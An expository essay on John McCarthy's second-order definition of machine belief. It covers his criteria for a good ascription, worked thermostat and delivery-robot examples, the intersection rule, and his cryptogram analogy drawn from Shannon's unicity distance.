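# Ascribing beliefs to programs: does a definition of belief pick out the sentences the designer built in?

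## The question McCarthy asked about programs and their beliefs

Belief ascription is the practice of saying what a person, an animal or a machine believes. Computers make an old problem with this practice concrete. If an engineer has built a program and knows every line of it, what determines which beliefs, if any, the program has? John McCarthy (1927–2011), the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took up this question in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He proposed a way of defining belief that would cover people, dogs, thermostats and reasoning programs. He mentioned in passing that he would be embarrassed if the definition fit some quite different set of beliefs just as well as the set a designer had deliberately put into a program.

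The essay appeared in *Philosophical Perspectives in Artificial Intelligence* (1979), a collection edited by Martin Ringle. A garbled version also circulated as a Stanford memo. McCarthy (1986) explained in a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that his secretary had printed the wrong file, which contained a false start.

### A program that stores sentences

McCarthy had in mind the Advice Taker, a program he first proposed at a symposium in Teddington, England, in 1958. Programmers normally instruct a computer with a sequence of orders. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) wanted a program that people could instruct mainly by telling it facts, along with a few statements of what they wanted from it.

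The program's memory would hold expressions, some of them sentences of a logical language. An "immediate deduction routine" would take a list of these sentences as premises and write down everything that follows from them in one step. Other procedures would choose the premises, and McCarthy expected the program's intelligence, if it had any, to lie in these procedures. Some conclusions would be commands, which the program would obey before starting the cycle again.

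McCarthy's worked example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program has the facts *at(I, desk)*, *at(desk, home)*, *at(car, home)*, *at(home, county)* and *at(airport, county)*, and a rule that *at* is transitive. It also has the facts that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and rules for when a person can walk or drive from one place to another. Its goal is *want(at(I, airport))*, and another rule says that if a sequence of actions would bring about something wanted, the program should do the first action. From these it deduces that walking leads to the car, that driving leads from there to the airport, and then *do(go(desk, car, walking))*. Deducing that last formula sets off the action.

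In the discussion after the talk, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who thought the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas, objected that *at* is not transitive. He took it to mean something like "part of or right next to", and if that relation were transitive, everything would be next to everything else. He was complaining about carelessness, but the exchange also shows that a formula in memory does not determine its own interpretation, since the program would draw the same conclusions whether McCarthy or Bar-Hillel was right about *at*.

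By 1979 McCarthy had expanded the imagined program to include camera images, lists of physical objects and stored procedures, all subordinate to a collection of logical sentences. By "subordinate" he meant that sentences would state what each data structure represents and what each procedure does. The program could get new sentences by inference, by computation on observations or by interpreting messages. The *built-in sentences* of such a program are those that its designer stores in it and intends it to believe.

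### Why speak of beliefs at all

McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when its complete listing is available. He granted that someone with the listing does not seem to need beliefs, since he can simulate the program together with its surroundings and derive its behaviour without any mental vocabulary. But the listing does not show which state the program is in at a given moment, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what an observer can find out about that state. A simulation might run a billion times too slowly, or require facts about the environment that nobody has. No finite number of simulations yields a general statement about how the program behaves. The beliefs may also be easier to understand than the code, and may best express how one program differs from another.

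The reason most relevant to his later worry is that the beliefs and goals an observer ascribes are likely to be close to the structure the designer had in mind, which helps in debugging. A repairer can reason in general terms about what information the program has, diagnose the fault as a false belief, and then read only enough of the code to see how the program represents that belief and what caused it. McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If it doesn't run a user's program, it may believe that he has just had his turn or that he has used up his quota. The repairer can often test such guesses with surprisingly little knowledge of the system's internals.

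To complete the repair, though, he has to find something in the machine that corresponds to the false belief. A different set of beliefs might predict the refusal equally well but match nothing the designer put in, and it would be of little use for finding the faulty entry.

### The intentional stance, and what McCarthy wanted beyond it

Dennett (1971) had argued along similar lines eight years earlier. In *Intentional Systems*, he asked how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. The player could work from the physical state of the hardware (the physical stance) or from the program, assuming it runs as designed (the design stance). Neither was practical against the best chess programs of the time. The player did better to ask what move would be most rational, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer had. Someone who takes this *intentional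 stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett called the decision to adopt the stance pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) added that anyone is free to adopt it or not, but that its success or failure with a given system is an objective fact.

McCarthy thought Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very similar to his own, but he also wanted criteria for deciding whether a particular machine has a particular belief, because a general justification for using mental words does not settle which ones to use. For example, he thought Dennett had ascribed too much to chess programs. Their beliefs almost always concerned single positions, and no program of the day could represent the thought that Black has a backward pawn on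 which White might put pressure. He distinguished using a law of logic from believing it. Many programs could infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q", but they had no sentences about that rule and could not reason about it.

McCarthy disagreed with Dennett again in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He called Dennett's justification perhaps "overly pragmatist" and said it needed more analysis of how systems physically represent beliefs. He also thought Dennett demanded too complete a structure of beliefs and goals, which he compared to starting the number system at 2 to persuade sceptics that numbers are useful. In notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance*, McCarthy (1990) rejected prediction as the whole aim, because one could predict the paths of the planets to any degree of accuracy and still not know that energy is conserved.

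### Three kinds of definition

On a *behavioural* definition, a system believes something if it acts, or is disposed to act, in a certain way. McCarthy objected that one mental state can keep another from showing in behaviour. For example, a man may think his colleague is thick-headed but be too polite to say so. McCarthy also argued, in what he called the clincher for AI, that behaviour does not identify the belief a programmer built in to produce it. The programmer could have produced the same behaviour in many other ways, and sometimes the belief does not produce it.

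Structural definitions are based on the state of the system instead. A *first-order* structural definition for one particular machine is a predicate B(s, p), true when the machine believes the sentence p in state s. For the Advice Taker, an obvious candidate makes B(s, p) true whenever p is among the sentences in memory. Any rule that specifies which sentences a machine believes in each of its states is an *ascription*. The observer chooses the language of the sentences for convenience, and the machine need not contain them. For example, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without containing any English.

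Such a rule is easy enough to write if the structure of the machine is known. McCarthy doubted that anyone could write a general rule, B(W, M, s, p), for every machine M in every world W. He wrote, "I think it is impossible," but offered no proof. He hoped for a theorem of logic showing that some definitions of the kind he was about to propose do not reduce to first-order ones. He also found support in the philosopher Donald Davidson, who had argued that even someone with full knowledge of an artificial man's physical structure could not define its mental qualities in physical terms.

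Four years later, McCarthy (1983) gave a fuller reason in *Ascriptionism*. He imagined a child who says, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." The child has not learned a rule of the form "X believes Y if and only if…", and adults have no such rule either. When asked for one, they are puzzled at first and then give plainly wrong answers. In doubtful cases, whether they ascribe a belief can depend on how the question came up. McCarthy concluded that belief is an approximate notion, a term in an informal theory that helps people make sense of behaviour. This is a good reason to stop looking for an exact rule, but a weaker reason to think that none exists. McCarthy himself allowed that people's ascriptions might follow a rule that they do not have in their heads.

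McCarthy's alternative in his 1979 essay was a *second-order* structural definition. In logic, a first-order predicate applies to things and a second-order predicate applies to predicates. McCarthy's predicate is β(W, M, B), which means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. Under this definition, we judge an ascription as a whole, rather than sentence by sentence as we would under a first-order definition. The criteria include consistency and how well the beliefs account for what the machine does. An ascription is good if it agrees with our ideas of what that machine would believe, even if many of those beliefs are false.

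### Two questions in one worry

McCarthy applies his definition of belief to programs that reason with stored sentences. He hopes it will "approve of" an ascription on which the program believes "the sentences explicitly built in", and says he would be somewhat embarrassed if it "approved as well or better of an entirely different set of beliefs".

McCarthy can only hope that a definition of belief will pick out the sentences the designer built in, because a program can store a sentence without believing it. Dennett gives the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheikh possesses the information in a sense, but not in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. The designer can therefore treat the sentences in memory as a hypothesis about what the program believes, and use the definition to check it on other grounds. McCarthy made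 the same distinction in his 1990 notes, where he wrote that sentences in a robot's memory can represent its beliefs, provided that they and their consequences also fit Dennett's criteria for the "most predictive" set.

The passage contains two questions. Does the *built-in ascription*, which attributes to the program exactly the beliefs its designer intended, meet the definition's criteria? And does a substantially different *rival ascription* meet them just as well?

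The answer to both could be yes. Some of the criteria are matters of degree, so one ascription can satisfy them better than another, but two can also satisfy them equally well. McCarthy pointed out that a second-order definition cannot guarantee that only one ascription will satisfy it. His thermostat is a mild example. One ascription gives it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. A slightly more complex one gives it a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He thought it was unclear which was better.

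The airport program allows a bigger difference. If it is connected only to a printer, we can read *car* throughout as a bicycle, *driving* as cycling and *airport* as the railway station. Every deduction still works. The beliefs are as consistent and as numerous as before, and they change as often. The printed plan is as sensible a way of reaching the station as it was of reaching the airport. But under this reading the program has different beliefs and a different goal. The reading looks perverse once the program controls a real car, so the example does not establish that rival ascriptions exist for the machines McCarthy cared about. It does show that whether the built-in ascription satisfies the definition is a separate question from whether it is the only one that does.

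That would matter because McCarthy says a system believes p provided that all the reasonably good ascriptions include p. If the bicycle reading is reasonably good, the program does not believe that the car is at home, since that reading leaves it out. Some of the built-in sentences would therefore not count as beliefs, even though the whole set would be a reasonably good ascription.

There are four main views on how serious a problem it is that the same program could be ascribed different beliefs. McCarthy thought that a reasonably complex program would almost never have a serious rival ascription, much as a cryptogram of reasonable length almost never has two sensible solutions. Others accept *indeterminacy*, the view that two ascriptions can be equally correct, with no further fact to decide between them. A third view is that a belief is a stored sentence with the right *internal role*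 (what the program infers it from, what it leads to, and which actions it affects), so a rival ascription that ignores the stored sentences is mistaken however well it predicts what the program does. Finally, some hold that programs have only *derived intentionality*, which means that their states get their meaning from the programs' makers or users. In that case, the designer's intention settles what the built-in sentences mean.

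## How the second-order definition judges a set of beliefs

We can write an ascription B(s, p) as a table, with the machine's states down the side, sentences along the top, and a tick wherever the machine believes the sentence in that state. McCarthy writes Bel(s) for the set of all sentences with a tick in state s. Even three states and three sentences give nine places for a tick, and so 2⁹ = 512 possible ascriptions, most of them absurd.

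McCarthy uses the second-order predicate β(W, M, B) to judge the whole table B at once. In *Ascribing mental qualities*, his notes for a talk, McCarthy (1987) described second-order definitions as "definitions based on satisfying axioms". Mathematicians define an ordering this way. "Taller than" and "older than" are both orderings because they satisfy the axioms (for example, if a is taller than b and b is taller than c, then a is taller than c), which mention neither height nor age. Similarly, β contains conditions that a list of beliefs might meet, but not the list itself.

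McCarthy says little about why the definition includes the world W, but some of its conditions depend on W. What the machine is connected to determines whether a belief is an observation and whether an action helps to achieve a goal, as with the airport program's car and printer.

Knowledge has a general first-order definition, one that applies to every machine. *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses such a definition, taken from earlier work on distributed systems and robots. Under this definition, a machine knows p if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine would be in its present internal state. But anything a machine knows in this sense is true, and McCarthy wanted to be able to say that a time-sharing system falsely believes a user has had his turn. The definition therefore doesn't settle his doubt about a first-order definition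 of belief.

### The seven criteria

McCarthy lists seven conditions on a good ascription. Some are requirements and others are only preferences, although his notation makes β simply true or false.

First, Bel(s) should contain sufficiently "obvious" consequences of some of its members. Without this restriction to the obvious, a machine that believed the axioms of arithmetic would also have to believe theorems that no one has yet proved. McCarthy gives no measure of obviousness. For the Advice Taker, one natural measure is whether the immediate deduction routine can derive the consequence in a single step.

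Beliefs should also change in a reasonable way as the machine's state changes. McCarthy wants each new belief to follow logically or plausibly from old ones, to arrive as a message, or to be an observation, meaning a belief about the environment based on information from the input lines. Beliefs should not change too rapidly.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give an exact condition of this kind. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings.) They replace the table of ticks with an "interpretation map", which assigns each state of the machine a set of probabilities for the hidden facts. The machine's next state must stand for the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives when those of its present state are updated on the latest input. Suppose a sensor reads "wet" 80% of the time when it is raining and 20%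 of the time when it is not, and the weather doesn't change. If the machine starts in a state that stands for a 50% chance of rain, its state must stand for 80% after one wet reading and about 94% after a second. A machine that remembers only its latest reading is in the same state after both readings, so this interpretation fails.

Under Biehl and Virgo's condition, the beliefs must be consistent with each other over time, but they need not be correct. Whether a machine has an interpretation that meets this condition depends only on the machine, so the condition does not use McCarthy's W. The condition also excludes a machine that updates its beliefs only approximately, which McCarthy's "reasonable" would allow.

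McCarthy prefers the set of beliefs to be as consistent as possible. He admits that logicians do not treat consistency as a matter of degree, but he expects that we will sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people. He suggests looking for areas of consistency, especially among beliefs that are true or false by their meaning alone. The possibility of inconsistent beliefs is another reason to require only the obvious consequences of a machine's beliefs. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if all consequences were required, a machine with two contradictory beliefs would believe every sentence.

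If some beliefs express goals ("It would be good if…"), we can ask whether the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals. The more behaviour an ascription accounts for in this way, the better. McCarthy would also like to treat changes in the machine's internal state as changes of belief, where this is reasonable.

Brafman and Tennenholtz show how an observer can work back from actions to beliefs. Their robot is looking for a can that is at A, B or C. It recognises the can from two metres away and prefers short trips. If the robot sets off on a line between A and B, we can infer that it considers those two positions plausible and has ruled out C. If it had thought only one position plausible, it would have gone straight there, and if it had thought all three plausible, it would have kept to the middle. The inference works only because they fix the robot's preferences and its rule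 for choosing under uncertainty in advance. McCarthy's observer has to ascribe the goals as well, and can offset a change in the beliefs by changing the goals.

McCarthy wants the beliefs of a machine that communicates to include whatever it asserts, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. The best ascription would explain the machine's messages as ways of furthering its goals. An observer can always defend a strange ascription by calling the machine a liar, but must then ascribe an extra goal to it.

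The condition on introspective beliefs is hardly a test, because McCarthy says only that we shall sometimes want to ascribe them, such as a machine's belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston. An example from his own house helps show when. It was too hot upstairs because a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but a valve was stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the heating system knew it couldn't shut off the water, since it could neither report the failure nor take it into account. Introspective beliefs also raise a technical problem, because a language that can describe the machine's beliefs may allow paradoxical sentences like "The machine does not believe this sentence". McCarthy suggests restricting the language to avoid them.

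Finally, McCarthy prefers economical ascriptions. The fewer beliefs we ascribe, and the less they change, the better, provided that they still account for the machine's behaviour and its changes of state. He gives an exact rule for one kind of case. Suppose that

∀s ∀p (B1(s, p) ⊃ B2(s, p)),

but not conversely. In other words, every belief in B1 is also in B2, and B2 has at least one more. If B1 accounts for all the state changes and outputs that B2 does, we should prefer B1. This ensures that a stone which does nothing and never changes gets no beliefs. McCarthy adds that a belief predicate which applies to a family of machines is better than one which applies to a single machine. Neither the exact rule nor the preference for families was in McCarthy's draft of April 1976, which otherwise had the same seven criteria.

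### The thermostat

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. The simpler of his two ascriptions gives it three possible beliefs and one goal, but no belief about whether the heat is on, what the weather is, or who won the battle of Waterloo.

This ascription does well on the criteria that apply. The beliefs come from observation, and the thermostat acts on them in a way that serves its goal. McCarthy calls the beliefs consistent because they are independent of one another. They are not quite independent, since a room cannot be both too hot and too cold, but the thermostat never believes both at once. It does no reasoning, so there are no consequences to check. Its messages to the furnace are commands, so there are no assertions to compare with its beliefs,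 and it has no introspective beliefs. The ascription is also economical across the whole family of thermostats, because the same beliefs apply to designs with different mechanisms for measuring temperature.

The alternative, with separate beliefs about the actual and the desired temperature, requires more sentences, and the beliefs change more often, but it is more useful for finding faults. If the room is cold and the thermostat does nothing, we learn from the simple ascription only that the thermostat falsely believes the room is OK. With the alternative, we can ask whether the thermostat is wrong about the temperature, because of a bad thermometer, or about the setting, because someone has moved the dial. McCarthy said he would use beliefs about the temperature if he wanted to consider errors in the thermometer.

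His exact rule for economy doesn't settle the choice between the two, because the result depends on how finely we divide the machine's states, and none of the criteria determines that. The rule applies only when one ascription contains the other, but we can extend the alternative with obvious consequences of its beliefs until it contains all three of the simple beliefs. For example, "The room is too cold" follows from "It is 60 degrees" and "It should be 68". The simple ascription is then better if it accounts for every state change, which it does if the thermostat's only states are the three that matter to the furnace. But if we also count the bending of the metal strip inside as the room warms from 60 to 61 degrees, only the alternative explains that change as a change of belief.

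McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He still wants to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because that may help someone repair it. He is therefore willing to ascribe a belief that no longer affects the furnace, though the thermostat's internal state still changes with the temperature.

### A delivery robot

The criteria conflict more sharply for a program that stores sentences. Consider a robot that carries parcels between two buildings, either along an open path or by a longer covered walkway. On a rainy day its memory contains four sentences:

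- It is raining.
- Rain makes the path wet.
- Avoid wet paths.
- Paris is the capital of France.

The rain sensor adds the first sentence when rain begins and deletes it when the rain stops. The designer wrote the other three. When a parcel arrives, a routine searches for a kind of path to avoid, a rule about what causes paths to be like that, and a sentence stating that the cause is present. If it finds all three, the robot takes the covered walkway; otherwise it takes the shorter open path. The routine never stores "The path is wet", and no routine reads the sentence about Paris. The robot sends no messages.

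We can compare four ascriptions, each of which also gives the robot the goal of delivering parcels quickly. The built-in ascription consists of the stored sentences. The lean ascription leaves out the sentence about Paris. The extended ascription adds two consequences of the stored sentences that the robot does not itself store, "The path is wet" and "The covered walkway is the way to go". The swapped ascription replaces "It is raining" with "It is not raining" and compensates by replacing "Avoid wet paths" with "Avoid dry paths". In dry weather, when the sensor's sentence is absent, the swapped ascription gives the robot no belief about rain, and the robot takes the shorter path as before.

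| | Built-in | Lean | Extended | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | Lacks "The path is wet" | Lacks "The path is wet" | Good | Lacks "The path is dry" |
| Reasonable change | Good | Good | Good | Doubtful: rain on the sensor produces a belief that it is not raining |
| Action that serves goals | Fits the route, with a missing step | Fits the route, with a missing step | Fits the route, with no missing step | Fits the route, with a missing step |
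| Economy | Worse than lean | Best, unless the missing step counts against it | Worse, unless the extra beliefs explain something | No smaller or larger than built-in |

The other three criteria do not distinguish between the four ascriptions. Each ascription is consistent, the robot asserts nothing, and it does nothing that calls for an introspective belief.

The extended ascription is better than the built-in one on consequences. It also gives a smoother explanation of the robot's route. With the built-in ascription we have to say that the robot avoids the path because it wants to avoid wet paths, even though it doesn't believe that this path is wet. But someone who cares more about economy can reply that the stored sentences already account for the route, since we can draw the missing conclusion for ourselves. McCarthy does not say whether obvious consequences matter more than economy,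 so his criteria give no verdict here. (In Brafman and Tennenholtz's framework the question does not arise, because a robot's belief is a set of situations that it considers plausible. The situations in which it is raining and rain makes the path wet are exactly those in which, in addition, the path is wet.)

The swapped ascription comes closest to the rival that McCarthy worried about. It has as many beliefs as the built-in one, they change at the same times, and they lead to the same route. We cannot reject it just because its belief about rain is false, since a good ascription can include false beliefs. The best objection is that a belief that it is *not* raining is hardly an observation if it appears whenever rain hits the sensor. This objection depends on facts about W. If a technician sent the signal by hand while the robot was on a workbench, there would be no rain for the belief to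 conflict with.

Communication would make a bigger difference. Suppose the robot prints "Delayed by rain" on its delivery slips. The built-in ascription already contains a belief that fits this message. To keep the swapped ascription, we would have to add a goal that involves lying or reinterpret the word "rain".

### The sentence about Paris

The lean ascription contains every belief in the built-in one except the belief about Paris, and here McCarthy's exact rule does apply. No routine reads the sentence about Paris, so the lean ascription accounts for every output and change of state that the built-in one does. Under the definition, we should therefore prefer the lean ascription, which leaves out a sentence that the designer put into memory and meant the robot to believe. This holds even though no one has found a radically different interpretation of the robot.

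The result depends on the sentence being useless, not just unused so far, because B(s, p) covers all the states the robot could be in, including those it never reaches. If the robot had a routine for answering questions, the Paris sentence would lead it to print "Paris" in some state, and the lean ascription would not account for that output.

McCarthy's rule for economy excludes the Paris belief because it considers only state changes and outputs. But McCarthy also says that an ascription must help to distinguish a machine's present state from its other possible states or from the states of other machines, and the Paris belief could serve that purpose. If a second robot stored a sentence about Berlin instead, the built-in ascription would differ between the two robots, while the smaller one would not. The Paris sentence would have been kept if McCarthy had also required the smaller ascription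 to distinguish machines just as well.

The preference for families of machines may also help pick out the sentences the designer built in. "The robot believes every sentence in its memory" is a simple rule that covers all robots of this design, whatever facts the designer gives them. The lean ascription can be stated as a rule for the same family, "The robot believes every stored sentence that some routine can use", but it is harder to apply because someone has to find out which sentences are idle in each robot. McCarthy states the two preferences almost side by side and does not say which is more important.

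We could also accept the result. A sentence that nothing in the robot can read is like a page in a closed book, and McCarthy thought a program might have to treat books as having "a passive form of knowledge". We could say the robot contains the information about Paris without believing it. On this view, the definition correctly shows that the designer was wrong about what the robot would believe.

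McCarthy expected related small discrepancies. In *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"* (1980), he imagined that someone had found a suitable ascription and that a search for others had turned up only "a few fringe variants", such as a change in the meaning of a proper name that occurs only once. "Paris" occurs only once in the robot's memory, so nothing else there prevents us from reading it as Lyon. McCarthy plainly did not regard such variants as a threat, but they matter more once we use his rule for individual beliefs.

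### When there are many good ascriptions

Under that rule, a machine believes only what *every* reasonably good ascription includes. McCarthy calls this the "intersection" of the good ascriptions.

The rule works badly when no ascription of beliefs to a machine satisfies the criteria. A claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true, so the machine would count as believing every sentence in the language. McCarthy points out that a second-order definition cannot guarantee that some ascription will satisfy it, so the rule must also require that at least one does.

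Once there is at least one reasonably good ascription, adding more can remove beliefs but never add them. Suppose the built-in, lean and extended ascriptions of the delivery robot are all reasonably good. They agree on three of the stored sentences: it is raining, rain makes the path wet, and avoid wet paths. The Paris sentence drops out because the lean ascription lacks it. The lean ascription only has to be good enough for this to happen, not better than the built-in one. The two consequences in the extended ascription also drop out, although leaving out "The path is wet" makes the remaining set worse on the criterion about obvious consequences.

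Suppose the swapped ascription is reasonably good too. The robot then no longer believes that it is raining or wants to avoid wet paths. Only "Rain makes the path wet" remains of the four stored sentences, and it doesn't explain why the robot takes the covered walkway. An intersection of good ascriptions can therefore be a bad ascription. If we added obvious consequences to the four ascriptions, all of them would include the belief that the covered walkway is the way to go, whatever beliefs about the weather they contained. In this example, the intersection would keep that belief, the one closest to the action, but lose the reasons for it.

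How often this happens depends on how many ascriptions are reasonably good. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) study a precise version of this question in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a machine by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. An observer ascribes beliefs and a goal to the machine by imagining an environment and an event in that environment that counts as success. The ascription is permissible if the machine's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that every machine has at least one permissible ascription and find that it generally has many.

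Some of these ascriptions are trivial. If the observer imagines an environment in which the machine is certain to succeed whatever it does, anything it does is optimal, and the rest of the environment can be anything he likes. If all such ascriptions were reasonably good, the intersection rule would leave the machine with no beliefs about its surroundings.

Requiring the ascribed beliefs to change reasonably over time would not rule out these ascriptions. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an ascription fits a machine now, a suitably updated version will still fit after the next input. The update follows Bayes' theorem, except that it also assumes the machine has not yet succeeded. The machine loses nothing by acting on this assumption, because if it had already succeeded, its later actions would make no difference to the goal. The guarantee can fail for machines with limited memory.

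The theorem shows that McCarthy cannot rely on rationality and sensible updating alone to keep the number of good ascriptions small. It does not show that his definition leaves every machine without beliefs, because his criteria are stricter. He wants goals to explain what the machine does, and a goal that it will achieve anyway explains nothing. McGregor and colleagues have no intersection rule, and they regard the variety of ascriptions as a strength, because an observer who takes the intentional stance can also choose how to apply it.

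Extra criteria can sometimes leave only one set of beliefs to choose. In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) developed McCarthy's proposal into a search for a combination of beliefs, preferences and decision strategy that fits an agent's behaviour and what we already know about it. They identified a class of "goal-seeking" agents that observers can model in this way. They also proposed two criteria for choosing between models that fit, and gave conditions under which only one model remains, in which case the intersection rule removes nothing.

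### How vague the criteria should be

Several of McCarthy's criteria are too vague to decide hard cases. He does not say how obvious a consequence must be, how rapid a change is too rapid, or how good an ascription must be to count as "reasonably good". The last threshold determines which ascriptions enter the intersection, and so what the machine believes. He also does not say how to weigh one criterion against another.

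The number of beliefs depends on the language the observer chooses. If he joins the robot's four stored sentences with "and", the count falls from four to one. McCarthy's exact rule avoids this problem because the observer checks whether one ascription contains another instead of counting beliefs. But the rule can't compare the built-in and swapped ascriptions, since neither contains the other.

McCarthy called his definition "deliberately imprecise" in the 1976 draft and "approximate" in the 1979 version. He agreed that vagueness would be a fault if the criteria allowed widely different ascriptions, or ones far from our intuitions. He expected further thought to make the criteria somewhat more precise without narrowing their use. But he thought they should stay rather vague, because we want to ascribe beliefs in a family of cases. Particular programs that reason about belief would still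 need precise axioms.

He also doubted that vagueness does much harm in practice. He argued that if systems of practical interest often had radically different and equally good ascriptions, we would notice ambiguities we could not resolve when ascribing beliefs to people we know. This is some evidence, but people who share habits of interpretation may settle on the same ascription without considering the others, so their agreement may reflect those habits as well as the criteria.

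McCarthy later defended this vagueness by comparing it to how people use the word "belief". Different people, and different machines, will ascribe beliefs by somewhat different rules, so he thought the important cases were those on which almost everyone agrees. He wanted to study how belief relates to wants and intentions in those cases, and he thought looking for the exact boundary of belief was pedantry. He had also observed that we may often want to check whether an ascription is acceptable, not find one from scratch. A designer who checks his own program already has a candidate ascription, and rough criteria may be enough to show that it is badly wrong.

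This is a reasonable defence for cases like the thermostat, where little depends on which ascription we choose. It does not help with the Paris sentence, which the definition's most exact rule excludes. Making the other criteria more precise would not restore the sentence unless one of them gave some weight to stored sentences that have no effect.

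## The view that a complex program has only one good interpretation

McCarthy answered his own worry with an analogy from code-breaking. A cryptogram is a message in cipher, and someone who solves one without the key has to work out the cipher and the message together. McCarthy wrote in 1979 that the solver guesses at the structure of the cipher, tries translations for parts of the text, and finishes when he has a cipher that would turn some plausible message into the cryptogram. The solver never proves that his solution is the only one, but people almost never find a second unless the cryptogram is very short.

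In the analogy, β corresponds to the general idea of encipherment and B to the particular cipher. An observer starts with a program's states and behaviour and looks for a rule that turns them into a sensible set of beliefs. McCarthy admitted that we can rarely prove that only one such rule exists, but he didn't expect anyone to find two.

If he is right, and the interpretation the designer had in mind when writing the sentences meets the criteria, then almost certainly no very different interpretation does. But the analogy does not show that the designer's interpretation meets them, so it does not help with the delivery robot's idle sentence about Paris.

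### How many letters it takes

McCarthy took the mathematics from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon asked how much of a cryptogram an enemy must intercept before only one solution remains. He assumed that the enemy knows the type of cipher but not the key, and has unlimited time.

Shannon's simplest worked case is the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. He put a pencil down at random in a book and got a message beginning "creas", from the middle of "increases". He then listed all 26 possible decipherments and calculated how likely each one was, given how often its letters occur together in English. After three letters, four readings still had a fairly high probability. After four letters, two remained, the wrong one ("pern") at 63% and the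 right one ("crea") at 37%, and after five only the right one was left.

Two quantities determine how quickly this happens. The first is the uncertainty about the key, H(K), which is the logarithm of the number of keys if all are equally likely. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed substitute, so it has 26! keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), and H(K) is about 88.4 bits. The second is the redundancy of the language, D, which measures how much spelling, grammar and usage restrict what can come next. A letter chosen at random carries 4.7 bits of information. If a letter of English text carries only about 1.5, the redundancy is about 3.2 bits per letter.

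Of all the possible strings of N letters, only a fraction of about 2^(−DN) is passable English. If deciphering with a wrong key produces more or less random letters, then the number of wrong keys that happen to produce passable English should be about

2^(H(K) − DN).

The expected number of wrong solutions falls to one when the message length N reaches H(K)/D, which Shannon called the unicity distance. For simple substitution, Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* gives this distance as 88.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 27.6 letters. Each further letter divides the expected number by about nine, so at 40 letters it is roughly one trillionth.

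Shannon reached nearly the same distance from different figures. He put the redundancy of English at 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or about 2.3 bits. Dividing the size of the whole key by that would give 38 letters. But a short message does not use the whole alphabet, and keys that differ only in the unused letters give the same reading. Shannon corrected for this by counting the different letters in typical passages, which reduced the distance to about 27. (If a passage of that length has 15 different letters, for example, only about 10¹⁹ keys differ in their effect on it, and 19 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 27.) The close agreement with the later figure is therefore partly luck. His experimental evidence was less precise but consistent with this distance. With 30 letters there was nearly always one solution, and with 20 it was usually easy to find several.

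The formula is only a rough guide for short texts. For the Caesar cipher, it gives a distance of 1.5 letters, but Shannon needed five. Pommerening attributes the difference to inexact steps in the derivation. The textbook *Cryptography* gives the same exponential fall in the number of wrong keys, with a warning that the estimate may be inaccurate for short texts. McCarthy needs only the exponential fall, not the exact distance, because a complex program is more like a book than a line of cipher.

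### The prisoner and the optimist

In December 1986, McCarthy (1986) wrote to Dennett about his paper "Evolution, Error and Intentionality". Dennett and others had described artifacts that can be interpreted in more than one way, such as a coin machine that would work equally well in two countries. McCarthy called these examples misleading and thought they were rare, arising only where the problem had some symmetry. In his view, most things that have an intentional interpretation have only one, and things produced by neither a designer nor natural selection almost never have any except trivial ones. Philosophers had imagined a chemistry book that was also a novel in another language. McCarthy thought this about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules happened to move away from his nose. He concluded that "reasonably elaborate robots" would also have only one interpretation.

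Shannon's paper gives an exact example of the point about symmetry. A language has two letters, 0 and 1, and the cipher either leaves a message unchanged or swaps the letters. If the sender uses 1 twice as often as 0, the enemy can find the key by counting letters, and he becomes more certain as the message gets longer. If the two letters are equally common and each is independent of the last, the message and its swapped version are equally probable, so the enemy cannot tell which is the original, however long the text.

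The delivery robot's swapped ascription, which reverses the belief about rain, is a similar case. Watching a thousand deliveries does not help an observer choose between the two readings, because each delivery fits both. The observer needs evidence that fits only one, such as rain falling on the sensor.

McCarthy also offered Dennett two substitution ciphers that do have two solutions. He gave one solution of each and set the other as a puzzle. The first, which has 30 letters, is "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"). The letter m occurs only once, in *mort*, and f does not occur at all, so the symbol for m could also stand for f. The message would then be "Le prisonnier est fort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is strong, he said nothing").

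Nothing else in the message changes, and the whole has no symmetry. The one loose letter is m, which occurs only once, in a place where a different letter also makes sense. The letter p also occurs only once, but it isn't loose, because only p makes a French word of "?risonnier".

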